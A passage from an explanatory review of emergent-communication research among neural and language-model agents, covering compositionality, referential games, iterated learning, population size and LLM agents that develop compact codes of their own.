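Carmeli and colleagues tested how much the sets mattered by reducing the number of practice targets from two to one. Accuracy hardly changed, but the match between symbols and features fell almost to chance. They also tried the method in several worlds.

| World | Accuracy without practice | Accuracy after practice on single features, with no further training | Accuracy after practice and further training |
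|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

In the first three worlds, agents that had only described single features could combine their symbols to describe new objects. The QR codes contained the same information as the lists of attributes, but a QR code has no recognisable part that means "red". Practising on single features did not help with the QR codes, and agents without that practice described new objects almost perfectly in a language that was not compositional. A large world full of shared features therefore need not favour a compositional language if the agents can't perceive those features as parts.

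The method also needs a good deal of help from the experimenter, who must know the features in advance to choose practice targets that share one. Carmeli and colleagues also set the message length to match the number of features. The languages were less compositional on photographs of everyday scenes, where the features are less clear.

The distractors also affect what a sender needs to express. Guo and colleagues (2022) summarised their finding in the title *Expressivity of Emergent Languages Is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*. Roughly, a context is complex if a message has to separate the target from many alternatives, and unpredictable if the alternatives keep changing. If a red circle always appeared beside the same blue square, the agents would never need a word for the circle's shape.

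In a world of fixed size, it is hard to increase both the number of candidates in a round and how much they change between rounds. Suppose there are 100 objects and the game draws candidates at random. With two candidates per round, the alternatives change constantly, but one attribute is often enough to tell them apart. With all 100 in every round, each object needs its own message, but the context never changes. Two random sets of 40 candidates share 40 per cent of their members on average, and two sets of 80 share 80 per cent. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the complexity of the contexts in training limits what a language can express.

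Agents can learn to vary what they say when the relevant features vary. Ohmer and colleagues (2022) told the sender which attributes would distinguish the target in each round. According to Bailey and colleagues, the agents developed a compositional language in which they mentioned only the relevant attributes and could also signal that an attribute was irrelevant. Winters, Kirby and Smith similarly found that the language people developed in experiments depended on what listeners had to distinguish, though the participants had to work out for themselves what was relevant.

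### Photographs and a thousand distractors

In most of these games, the agents chose among a few simple objects. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues used photographs, populations of agents and more than a thousand distractors. Finding one picture among a thousand takes about ten bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two, so a message about brightness alone would leave far too many candidates.

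Bailey and colleagues report that agents trained in the usual way, by reward, identified 76 per cent of new targets, compared with fewer than one in a thousand by guessing. Accuracy rose above 98 per cent when the researchers added a standard technique that discourages an agent from changing its behaviour too much at once. The lower figure therefore reflected unstable training more than any limit on what such agents could express.

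Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues warn that methods for making languages more compositional in toy games may be useless or even harmful in realistic ones. The warning applies to much of the evidence about vocabularies and sets, which comes from worlds with a short list of attributes. For instance, Rita and colleagues' method of training receivers raised topographic similarity for lists of attributes but not for portraits.

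The warning still applied in 2026. Bailey and colleagues ran the published code of many studies and estimated that most senders had fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of a vision model small enough for a mobile phone.

### Worlds that agents have to explore

The foraging games of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues required agents to move around and act together, whereas agents shown a photograph, even a complicated one, only have to look at it. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it and the score of one of the two items. The agents couldn't see each other, but they had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each could send one of four symbols.

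Pairs that had trained together succeeded in 98.7 per cent of games, but an agent paired with an exact copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5 per cent. Each agent had learned to interpret its partner's signals but not to use them itself. Trained partners in the same situation sent the same symbol only about a fifth of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance with four symbols.

Agents' success with copies of themselves rose to 96.8 per cent when they also played against themselves during training (self-play), and to 94.4 per cent without self-play when the population had three agents instead of two. In a ring of 15 agents that trained only with their neighbours, self-play also helped agents understand others they had never met, though they understood each other less well the farther apart they were. The world was the same in all these cases, so generalisation to new partners depended on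 whom the agents had trained with.

The environment had a clearer effect on what the agents communicated about. In a second game, two items appeared one after the other, and the agents had to collect them in that order. They could exchange messages only when they stood next to each other, and by then the items might be out of sight. The researchers could use the messages to identify when and where an item had appeared with better than chance accuracy. The agents had developed a way to refer to past events because the game required it.

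Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also removed the messages. In games where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could easily guess which was better, agents with messages succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Agents without messages succeeded 60 per cent of the time if they could see each other and 40 per cent if they couldn't. Like the Minecraft players who pointed instead of inventing words, these agents could partly make up for the lack of messages by watching their partner.

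#### Properties that no single picture shows

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026), agents had to communicate about properties that are not directly visible. They watched videos of a ball that slid down a ramp and bounced. Friction affected how fast the ball slid, and elasticity affected how high it bounced. Each property had five levels, and five of the 25 combinations appeared only in the test. A receiver compared the messages about two balls and had to decide which was more elastic and which had more friction.

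In the basic version, one agent watched each ball and sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five. This allowed 25 messages, one for each kind of ball. In other versions, several agents divided up the frames of the same video, and each sent its own two symbols. Kaszyński counted a language as compositional if its positional disentanglement was above 0.4.

| Set-up | Runs with a compositional language | Accuracy on new combinations |
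|---|---|---|
| Two agents, two symbols each | 43 of 80 | 79.3% in these runs, 75.9% in the others |
| Two agents, four symbols each | 7 of 20 | 87.1% |
| Three agents, two symbols each | 20 of 20 | 98.1% |
| Four agents, two symbols each | 80 of 80 | 98.3% |
| Four agents, two symbols each, random frames | 20 of 20 | 97.3% |

Nearly half of the two-agent runs ended without a compositional language, although the vocabulary was much smaller than the number of meanings. With three or four agents, every run produced a compositional language. The version with random frames rules out the explanation that one agent always watched the slide and another always watched the bounce.

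Kaszyński concludes that the improvement came from the division among agents, not from the greater number of symbols. The control for this is incomplete because the four agents sent eight symbols between them, while the single observer in the control sent only four. Doubling that observer's symbols also raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points, so longer messages may account for part of the four agents' success. But they can't easily explain the change in structure, since languages with four symbols were compositional less often than those with two.

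Dividing up the video may work for the same reason as erasing memory did in Kottur and colleagues' game. Agents that can't coordinate their symbols can't easily build one long name together, so each has to send something useful on its own. New receivers also regularly replaced the old ones in all these runs, and without this pressure only a fifth of the two-agent runs became compositional.

Kaszyński also tested whether a compositional language would be useful for a new task. A new receiver, using messages from the unchanged sender, had to decide whether one ball's elasticity was greater than the other's friction. It was right 93.8 per cent of the time. Erasing a symbol it needed lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and erasing an irrelevant one lowered it by less than three. But the language was not useful for a different kind of question. Another receiver, which had to name the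 level of a single ball's elasticity from its message, was right only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The results were less impressive on real footage of objects falling and bouncing. A compositional language emerged in 30 per cent of runs with two agents and 90 per cent with four. But the receiver judged both mass and bounciness correctly in only 52.8 per cent of comparisons with four agents, compared with 55.0 per cent with two. As in Chaabouni and colleagues' earlier experiments, more compositional languages were not necessarily more successful.

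Adding a property to the world has little effect on agents' language if their vision can't detect it. In a further test, two identical-looking balls collided, and only their movement afterwards revealed which was heavier. Four agents were right 87.4 per cent of the time with a vision system trained on video, and 77.7 per cent with one trained on still images.

#### Thirty-seven kinds of data

A study from the Free University of Brussels (VUB) and the University of Namur covered a much wider range of worlds. It used 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wines, measurements of planets around other stars, and pictures of birds and faces, according to an October article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*). The agents started without words, so they invented them while working in pairs and adjusted the concept behind each word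 according to whether communication succeeded. Gradually, the whole population came to share a vocabulary.

Each word stands for a typical example in the data, so people can examine what it means. One aim is to let machines communicate about things that human languages describe poorly, such as sonar or infrared readings, even if two sensors of the same type give slightly different values. The study suggests that agents can agree on words in many kinds of world. However, a shared vocabulary doesn't have to be compositional, and the paper describes how the agents developed words without covering how they combined them.

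### Harder cases than in training

All these agents faced tests about as difficult as their training. The combinations, photographs or partners were new, but the scenes didn't contain more objects, and the targets weren't harder to tell apart from the distractors. Samiei and colleagues instead trained agents on simple scenes and tested them either on scenes with more objects or on distractors that closely resembled the target.

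A sender that has only seen single objects may have learned to say "red square". If the target then shows a red square and a blue circle, while a distractor shows a red square and a green triangle, "red square" is true of both and the receiver has to guess. Similarly, "dog" is a good description among cars and aeroplanes but not among other dogs.

The agents had a vocabulary of ten symbols and trained with messages of three or four symbols. In the test, they picked the target from 100 candidates. Agents trained with the standard reward method found 87 per cent of the targets when each picture showed one handwritten digit, as in training, and 26 per cent when it showed two. With photographs, accuracy was 86 per cent when the candidates were random and 31 per cent when they were of the same class.

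The channel was large enough, since four symbols from a vocabulary of ten form 10,000 messages, but the agents had never needed to use them for such fine distinctions. Letting them send longer messages didn't help much, because they had no practice using the extra symbols. Accuracy levelled off or fell as the messages grew.

#### A sender that checks its own message

Samiei and colleagues' remedy lets the sender revise its message before sending it. The sender first plays alone, describing an object and then interpreting its own description, much like Bunyan and colleagues' agents in their private practice. It then learns to communicate with a receiver. After training, the sender still has the network it used to interpret its own messages and can use it to predict how the receiver will understand a new one.

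At test time, the sender drafts a message, interprets it and measures how similar the result is to the target and to each distractor. It then adjusts the network that writes messages so as to reduce

−log [exp(s(m, t)/τ) / Σₒ exp(s(m, o)/τ)].

Here s(m, t) is the similarity between the message and the target, the sum covers all the candidates o, including the target, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The result is close to zero if the message fits the target much better than any other candidate. If the message fits the target and one distractor equally well, and fits no other candidate, the result is log 2, the same as for an even guess between two candidates. The sender repeats this adjustment up to 300 times, and the message may be longer than any in training. The receiver doesn't change and gives no feedback.

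The table compares the same kind of agent with and without the check. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that the check recovered.

| Change from training to test | Accuracy in familiar conditions | Accuracy in harder conditions | With the self-check | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits instead of one | 90% | 48% | 59% | 27% |
| Two shapes instead of one | 89% | 48% | 56% | 20% |
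| Distractors from the same class | 90% | 44% | 71% | 59% |
| Everyday scenes that look alike | 89% | 50% | 67% | 41% |

The check helped in every case but never restored the original accuracy. It recovered more of the lost accuracy when the distractors were similar than when there were more objects. This may be because a sender that can already describe a dog just has to be more precise to distinguish it from another dog, whereas a sender that has never described two things at once has to find a way to do so.

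Part of the advantage comes from extra information, because the sender adjusts its message to the exact distractors in the round. Samiei and colleagues therefore also let the sender adjust once to the harder pictures in general, without labels. This kept most of the gain for the digits and the photographs from one class, but less than half for the shapes and everyday scenes.

The check also relies on the receiver understanding messages much as the sender does. After too many adjustments, accuracy fell again because the messages suited the sender's own interpretation too closely. The check is also slow, taking about 44 milliseconds per picture of two digits instead of 0.15.

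The revised messages don't look much like what a person would say. Someone who realises "the dog" is ambiguous will usually keep the words and add some, as in "the dog with the torn ear". Samiei and colleagues' sender sometimes extended its first message in this way, but at other times it replaced the whole message, and the meanings of its symbols could change in the process. The new signal worked in the new situation, but it wasn't necessarily built from parts the two agents already shared.

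#### Within the training range or beyond it

So far, agents generalise much better within the complexity of their training than beyond it, but how far beyond they can go depends on what has changed. Samiei and colleagues' agents trained with 31 distractors and coped well with 99, as long as these were random. They also did fairly well with photographs that averaged about 42 labelled regions in training and 88 in testing. Accuracy fell from 63 to 53 per cent, and the self-check raised it to 65. Doubling the number of regions caused much less difficulty than adding a second object did for agents that had only ever seen one.

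People find such changes difficult too. In *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026), a speaker used at most eight characters to describe pictures of objects, some arranged in rows and columns. The test included larger quantities and new kinds of object. Ten pairs of people chose the right picture 87 per cent of the time, and neural networks between 57 and 72 per cent. On questions with new quantities, people's accuracy fell to 73 per cent, compared with 69 for the best network. The gap was much larger for new kinds of object, 84 against 58 per cent.

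The comparison favours people, who already knew how to count and had digits and a plus sign among their characters. But some pairs also set aside codes for things they had not yet seen, without any instruction, which the networks had no reason to do.

Agents get no reward for preparing in this way if every situation they meet in training is equally simple. Researchers usually respond by making the training world more complex, but Samiei and colleagues point out that this assumes researchers know in advance how complex the agents' situations will become.

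## Making artificial agents teach new learners

Training agents in a more complex world prepares them only for situations their designers thought of. Designers can also put pressure on a language by repeatedly adding agents that don't know it. These newcomers have to learn the language from what the others produce, however simple their world is. In the early simulations of iterated learning, this turned random strings into grammar, but Kirby and Brighton had given their learners a preference for reusing parts. Ordinary neural networks aren't built with such a preference, so it was unclear whether the method would work with them.

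### Three phases of a generation

In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) adapted iterated learning to a referential game between two networks. Each of the 64 objects had one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and most of the agents used two-symbol messages. Each generation had three phases.

1. In the learning phase, two untrained networks replace the old sender and receiver. The new sender studies objects together with the messages that the old sender gave them. The new receiver then practises the game with the new sender, which stays fixed while the receiver catches up.
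2. In the interacting phase, the two agents play the game and both learn from the rewards.
3. In the transmitting phase, the sender produces a message for every object, and the next sender will study these messages.

The first sender of all studies random messages.

Playing the game removes ambiguity, because a receiver will often choose wrongly if two objects share a message. But the game doesn't favour compositional languages, since a holistic one can identify all 64 objects just as well. Ren and colleagues therefore expected any gain in structure to come from the learning phase. The receiver's separate practice helps to protect that gain. Without it, the sender's language lost some of its structure as soon as the sender began to play with an untrained receiver.

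### Why networks learn compositional messages faster

Ren and colleagues explain the gain with two small languages that differ only in their words for boxes.

| Object | Compositional language | Holistic language |
|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba |
| red box | ba | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab |
| red circle | bb | bb |

When a sender learns *ab*, the message for the blue circle, training changes weights that the network also uses for other blue things. The sender therefore becomes more likely to start its message for the blue box with *a*. This is correct in the compositional language, but in the holistic language the message for the blue box starts with *b*. Learning about the circle has then made the sender worse at describing the box, and it will need more examples to correct the error.

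This tendency is an inductive bias, although nobody designed it for language. It exists because networks treat similar inputs similarly, and it also depends on how the objects are encoded. Ren and colleagues encoded colour and shape separately, so any two blue objects shared part of their input.

A sender that studies an irregular language therefore starts by producing a more regular version of it. With more training, it learns the exceptions, and its language becomes as irregular as its teacher's. If training stops before then, the next sender will study the more regular version and may regularise it further. A gain in regularity is likely, though not guaranteed, if training stops at the right time.

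The table shows the average results for the last 10 of 80 generations.

| Rounds of study for each new sender | Success in the game | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 93% | 0.84 |
| 1,500 | 96% | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 0.84 |

With 100 rounds, senders learned too little for anything to accumulate. With 8,000, they had time to copy more of the irregularities.

The bottleneck in Ren and colleagues' main experiments was therefore training time, whereas in Brighton's model it was that learners never heard most of the signals. The old sender described every object, and at one example per round, a new sender with 1,500 rounds studied each object about 23 times. It had all the evidence it needed to copy the language but not enough time to memorise it. Similarly, in Bunyan and colleagues' simulation without a bottleneck, structure developed because the original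 language was hard to copy.

Other neural agents do face Brighton's kind of bottleneck, including those in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026).

### Structure and new objects

Ren and colleagues present two languages, one from a pair of agents that stayed together throughout and one from the last generation of a chain. The words for six of the objects show how the languages differ.

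| Object | Same pair throughout | New agents each generation |
|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | aa |
| blue circle | da | ab |
| blue square | ae | af |
| red box | cg | da |
| red circle | fa | db |
| red square | bg | df |

In the language from the chain, *a* at the start means blue and *d* means red, and the second letter gives the shape. The whole language had a topographic similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.23 for the other language. Both worked well in the game with familiar objects.

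The researchers then kept some of the objects out of training and tested whether the agents could communicate about them.

| Agents replaced in each generation | Success on new objects, 8 of 64 kept out | Success on new objects, 32 of 64 kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Receiver only | 9% | 12% |
| Sender only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

These gains are striking for such a small world. Chaabouni and colleagues found that pairs of agents failed on every new combination in a world of 100 objects and needed a much larger one to succeed. The comparison is rough, because receivers in that study had to reconstruct the object, while those in Ren and colleagues' study only had to choose it. Still, it suggests that teaching new learners can partly make up for a simple environment.

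New learners may also partly offset the disadvantage of a large vocabulary. In one version, the agents had 72 symbols, more than enough to give each of the 64 objects its own. Topographic similarity still reached 0.79, and success on new objects was 83 per cent. Agents that repeatedly have to learn the language quickly may therefore not need the small vocabulary that Bailey and colleagues consider necessary for compositionality.

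When Ren and colleagues varied how long the agents studied, topographic similarity and success on new objects correlated at 0.93. The amount of study could have affected both, so this doesn't prove that structure caused the success. Still, the result differs sharply from that of Chaabouni and colleagues, who found no correlation in their experiments.

### Replacing only some of the agents

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) had already tried a simpler arrangement, in which one sender taught 50 receivers in turn. The game used 32 objects, and an untrained receiver replaced the previous one every 6,000 training steps. For comparison, other senders kept the same receiver for all 300,000 steps.

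Both arrangements ended with about 97 per cent success, but the average topographic similarity was 0.59 with new receivers and 0.51 without. The difference is small, but Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times. New receivers also learned the more structured languages faster. When the same two agents stayed together, their language became harder to teach as training went on.

Li and Bowling found that a group of receivers with different amounts of experience put less pressure on the sender than a group who all started learning together. With ten receivers, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56 when they replaced one at a time, but rose to 0.59 when they replaced all ten at once.

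A simple calculation suggests why. An experienced receiver was right about 90 per cent of the time, while a newcomer guessing among five objects was right 20 per cent of the time. If one of N receivers is new, the average success is

(0.9(N − 1) + 0.2)/N.

This gives 20 per cent for a single receiver, 55 per cent for two and 83 per cent for ten, almost exactly what Li and Bowling measured. A sender with ten receivers can ignore a newcomer and lose little reward, but a sender with only one receiver loses most of its reward and starts trying other messages.

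The training rule encouraged this by giving the sender a small bonus for varying its messages. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus, introducing new receivers no longer had a visible effect. Part of the benefit therefore came from new receivers disrupting training and making the sender experiment, and it isn't clear that children affect their parents' language in this way.

Cogswell and colleagues (2019) had more success with gradual replacement. According to Bailey and colleagues, Cogswell's team drew pairs from a population to play Kottur and colleagues' question-and-answer game, and regularly replaced experienced agents with untrained ones. The languages became more compositional. The results may differ because these newcomers had to send symbols as well as interpret them, whereas Li and Bowling's sender never had to learn another agent's language. Ren and colleagues' results also suggest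 that new senders matter more than new receivers, at least for describing new objects.

Dagan and colleagues (2020) replaced the least successful agents with altered copies of the most successful ones, so the design of the networks evolved along with the language. This improved success and topographic similarity more than replacing agents at random did.

### What later work confirmed

In their 2026 survey, Bailey and colleagues conclude that periodically resetting receivers is an effective way to make languages more compositional. Standard remedies for overfitting are also effective, although they helped less than new receivers in experiments by Rita, Pietquin and colleagues.

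New receivers may therefore help both because they learn structured messages faster and because they haven't yet adapted to their partner's peculiarities. The argument from human language covers only the first of these, ease of learning. If most of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting to a partner, engineers could get it without a succession of learners.

More structure also doesn't always improve generalisation. Kaszyński trained pairs of agents to describe bouncing balls. When the receivers stayed the same, the agents were right 93.6 per cent of the time in training but 77.7 per cent on new combinations. Regularly replacing receivers made compositional languages more common, but average accuracy on new combinations was still about 78 per cent. Bailey and colleagues cite similar evidence from Perkins (2021), who found that iterated learning raised topographic similarity in games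 with images, but that accuracy on new cases sometimes fell as it rose.

New learners also can't reuse parts they don't perceive. Guo (2019), in *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, had agents describe how many objects of each kind a set contained. When the agents had to work out the numbers, their messages worked for new sets but were not compositional by human standards. Iterated learning raised the messages' topographic similarity. The languages became clearly compositional when Guo gave the agents each number as a separate feature. People had similar trouble with the random triangles in Carr and colleagues' experiments.

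### Learners that preserve variation

In other experiments, new learners hardly changed the language. *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning* (Lian, 2025) reports work at Leiden University, first published in 2021, in which neural agents learned to describe routes on a grid. A route of two steps up, three left and one down could be described as "up 2 left 3 down 1". The first agent learned three equally common ways to show the order of the steps. Some descriptions listed the steps in order, others numbered them with markers and listed them in any order, and the rest did both.

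Using both word order and markers is redundant, and human languages tend to rely mainly on one or the other. But the agents kept using word order, markers, or both in roughly the same proportions for 20 generations, apart from a growing number of faulty descriptions. When Lian gave each learner only half of the examples, the proportions still hardly changed, and the agents became slightly worse at understanding.

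This bottleneck wasn't severe. There were about 89,000 possible routes, so half of the training data still gave learners tens of thousands of examples of a language with only four directions, three numbers and a few markers. Each learner could also train until it stopped improving, whereas Ren and colleagues stopped training before that point. The language already had reusable parts, so the experiment tested whether agents would remove an inconsistency, not whether they would invent a compositional language.

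Lian compares the agents' behaviour to probability matching, in which people use each variant about as often as they have heard it. When a task is difficult, people tend to use the most common variant even more often than they heard it. A very slight tendency of this kind can change a language. Suppose that learners hear one of two variants a share x of the time and then use it a share

xᵏ / (xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ)

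of the time. If k is 1, they match what they hear, and a variant that starts at 60 per cent stays there. If k is 1.1, the first learner uses it 61 per cent of the time, which nobody would notice, but the twentieth uses it 94 per cent of the time.

The agents in the chain also chose their descriptions by sampling, much like the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's model who did not amplify a weak bias. Other training methods may produce agents that copy their teachers less faithfully. Bailey and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained new senders to imitate a community of older ones. The new senders leaned more towards structured languages when they learned from rewards than when they learned directly from correct examples, probably because rewards encourage an agent to settle on one successful option instead of reproducing them all.

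Lian's agents also never had to communicate successfully, which became a problem when Lian made them prefer short descriptions. In the mixed language, they first dropped the unnecessary markers, as people might, but later generations dropped whole steps of the route, which made the language useless.

In *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024), agents had to make themselves understood as well as learn a language. They first learned sentences such as "Tom Jerry chase", sometimes with a marker after the name of the one being chased. As before, learning alone did not make the languages more regular. The agents then practised by sending messages to themselves and were rewarded for understanding them. They gradually dropped the markers, and did so faster if the word order already showed who was chasing whom. The tendency to simplify the language therefore came from using it.

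### Why larger groups don't always help

In laboratory experiments, larger groups of people have developed more structured languages, but the evidence from real languages is doubtful. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested the effect with neural agents in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*. They used populations ranging from two senders and two receivers to twenty of each, and paired them at random so that senders described objects with four attributes to receivers. Larger populations did not develop more structured languages, and they were slightly worse at describing new objects.

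All these agents learned at the same speed, so Rita and colleagues varied how often each agent updated its weights after a game. In the smallest populations, languages were most compositional when the senders learned much faster than the receivers. A receiver that learns very quickly can learn almost any code, so the sender can succeed without improving it. If the receiver learns slowly, the sender has to adapt and will do better with messages that are easy for the receiver to learn.

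The researchers then gave every agent a random learning speed. As the population grew from two to twenty of each kind, compositionality rose by an average of 22 per cent, while success on new objects stayed about the same. They suggest that larger groups are more likely to contain extreme agents, especially slow receivers. If a tenth of receivers are very slow, the chance that a group of N contains at least one is

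1 − 0.9ᴺ,

or 19 per cent for a group of two and 88 per cent for a group of twenty.

Even the largest mixed populations did worse than the best of the smallest ones, whose learning speeds the researchers had chosen. Population size may therefore have mattered little, except as a way to get a useful mixture of agents. In a human community, adults who learn a second language might correspond to slow receivers, but Rita and colleagues acknowledge that the link between training speed and human behaviour is unclear.

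### Limited memory and taking turns

Galke and colleagues think that limited memory also explains why group size affects people and neural networks differently. If ten people each had their own words for 64 objects, someone who wanted to understand them all would have to remember 640 words, but a shared language with eight words for colours and eight for shapes would need only 16. The larger the group, the more people gain from a regular language. A network with enough capacity can store all 640 words, so it needs a regular language less.

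Galke and colleagues propose recreating this pressure with smaller networks, but Resnick and colleagues' results count against that. Ren and colleagues' results suggest, however, that limiting study time may have much the same effect as limiting memory, since even a large network needs time to learn exceptions.

Galke and colleagues also proposed letting agents take turns as speaker and listener and share some of their weights between the two roles, since people can say anything they understand. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Emergent communication and learning pressures in language models*, report that larger populations did develop more compositional languages when each agent combined a sender and a receiver. Lian and colleagues likewise found that larger groups of agents with both roles developed less redundant languages. Some of the difference between people and networks therefore came from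 how researchers set up the agents.

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) provide more direct evidence that networks and people share a bias towards structure. They repeated an experiment that had tested how well people learned languages with different amounts of structure, this time giving the same languages to small recurrent networks and to GPT-3, a large language model. As Galke and Raviv summarise the results, all three kinds of learner described new things better after learning a more structured language. The networks' descriptions also became more similar to people's.

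GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of human text, so it could have picked up this preference from human languages. The small networks started from scratch, so they are better evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on knowing a human language. But the researchers designed the languages in this experiment, and a network that benefits from structure it is given won't necessarily create it in a language of its own.

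### Which human pressures agents face

Neural agents now face two of the pressures on human language in much the same form. New agents must learn from the messages of earlier ones, and ambiguous messages lead to failure. Ren and colleagues' agents needed both pressures, as did the people in Kirby and colleagues' experiment.

Researchers have mostly only approximated the other pressures. Ren and colleagues' senders studied every object but had their training cut short, whereas children hear only some of the sentences they will need. Random learning speeds are at best a crude substitute for the differences between people. Most networks also learn from fewer teachers than people do. According to *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), research on neural iterated learning has concentrated on generations of a single agent. A child hears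 many people who don't all speak alike and has to settle on a way of speaking.

That is also where the agents' biases may matter most. Networks readily extend what they learn about one blue object to another, so they can turn an irregular language into a compositional one when they have too little time to memorise it. But if their teachers say the same thing in several ways, networks with enough time and examples may learn every variant. Replacing such agents more often would not make their language more regular, because each newcomer would faithfully copy the previous one's inconsistencies.

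## Agents that start from human language

Neural agents in a signalling game have to invent a language, but agents built on large language models already have one, because those models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict text. One of these agents can describe a blue circle in English the first time it sees one, and another will understand.

Language models never had to cope with an open-ended world, and they learn from far more text than any child hears. But if the argument from human language is right, the languages in that text got their reusable parts from people who did live in such a world and learned from limited examples. Agents that start from these models would inherit those parts. Researchers can then test whether new demands, such as a need to be brief, preserve or reduce the generality of the inherited language. Like experiments with people, these tests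 won't show how a first language begins.

Unlike the neural agents in signalling games, these agents usually keep fixed weights during an experiment and learn only from the text they receive before each move, such as a list of earlier messages and whether they worked. If the experimenter leaves something out of that text, the agent in effect forgets it.

### When a shorthand is worth agreeing on

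In Dafoe and colleagues' comparison of divers and signers, the large one-time cost was learning a full language. Language models come with that cost already behind them, so it is now the special code that takes extra effort. Let e be the number of words an instruction takes in English, s the number it takes in code, and a the number of words the agents spend agreeing on the code. If the instruction comes up n times, the code saves words when

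n(e − s) > a.

Suppose an instruction takes 20 words in English and two in code, and agreeing on the code takes 60. The code saves words overall once the agents have used it four times. An instruction that comes up only once or twice is better left in English.

Agents can save more by agreeing on codes for parts of a message, such as each medicine and each dose. But these codes are useless for anything else, so a shorthand can be fully compositional and still not extend beyond one task.

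This does little harm if the agents can return to English for everything else, as divers can speak again when they surface. Some experiments prevent the agents from using English by allowing only made-up words or a few symbols.

### Learning an artificial vocabulary

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave pairs of Llama 3 models an artificial language to learn and use. The language was holistic at first, so words for similar things had nothing in common. The models learned words for 15 meanings and then used the language to communicate in a referential game. The researchers used another 12 meanings, which the models had not studied, to test whether they could extend the language.

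With use, the languages became more structured, and the models communicated more successfully and generalised better to the 12 new meanings. In Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, pairs of people who kept playing together hardly changed their holistic names. The models may have been less able than people to keep using arbitrary words, or quicker to give similar things similar names because they were trained on so much text in which people do so.

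Kouwenhoven and colleagues also passed languages along chains of eight generations. The languages became easier to learn, as they do in chains of people, but some vocabularies degenerated. Messages grew longer, and more of them stood for several meanings.

The ambiguous languages in the 2008 experiment with people were at least economical, whereas the models' messages were longer and conveyed less. The models probably faced no penalty for extra length, just as the early neural agents had faced none. Agents can also succeed in a referential game despite a good deal of ambiguity.

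Ambiguity also makes success with new meanings harder to interpret. A learner can easily extend a vague word like *tuge* to a new object, but communication generalises only if the receiver can identify that object from the word.

The same group later compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. All three kinds developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The models' languages differed subtly from people's, and those of mixed pairs were closer to people's than to the models'. The human partners therefore seem to have influenced the shared language more, as learners with stronger biases did in Navarro's chains. Because the members of each pair developed their vocabulary together, the comparison doesn't show whether a person could easily join two models that already had an established language.

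### A sick alien and a distant doctor

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for studying how languages develop among agents built on language models. Simon Kirby, who worked on the early simulations and laboratory chains, also helped design it. In the GlossoGen experiments, agents could start in English and had a reason to abandon it.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes the main task. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger can see its symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, so the stranger calls a doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The two agents have to exchange what they know, and the patient gets worse if they take too long.

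The agents began in plain English but developed their own vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds, although nobody had told them to use a code and they had no reason to hide their messages. The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which a full English sentence shrank within several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. The platform also has other tasks, and Schmidt Sciences illustrates the change with a game of spot the differences.

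Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identify three conditions for a new language to emerge. The agents must be under pressure to communicate efficiently, they must run on strong models, and they must have a "postmortem" between rounds in which they can agree on conventions. Without pressure, agents that share English have little reason to replace it. The postmortem makes a code easier to set up, because the agents can discuss it when no patient is waiting. It is also an example of what LaCroix calls reflexivity, since the agents use their existing language to decide how they will communicate in the next round.

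#### New words and new agents

The resulting languages were compositional and morphologically productive. Speakers of a morphologically productive language can form new words from familiar pieces, as English speakers do when they add *-ed* to a verb they have just learned. This finding bears most directly on expressing new meanings, because a list of memorised codes provides no way to form a new code.

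The code "@D8fB" might be an arbitrary label for one whole instruction, or each character might have its own meaning, so that changing the 8 to a 9, for example, would change only the dose. Telling the two apart requires comparing many messages or giving the receiver a combination it has never seen.

The codes might also be a way of encoding English, and the project leaves open whether they are that or new languages. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the languages depart from the models' English habits far enough to be incomprehensible to people, but an encoding of English can be incomprehensible too. Most people can't understand Morse code, though it can express anything English can, and an English abbreviation can be unreadable to outsiders and still follow English grammar.

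The distinction matters a great deal for the argument from human language, though it may not matter much to an engineer who only wants agents to cope with new patients. If the codes are encoded English, their reusable parts come from English, and the pressure to be brief only made the codes shorter. If the agents built the parts themselves, that pressure did more to create them, although the agents had still learned from English that a language can have parts.

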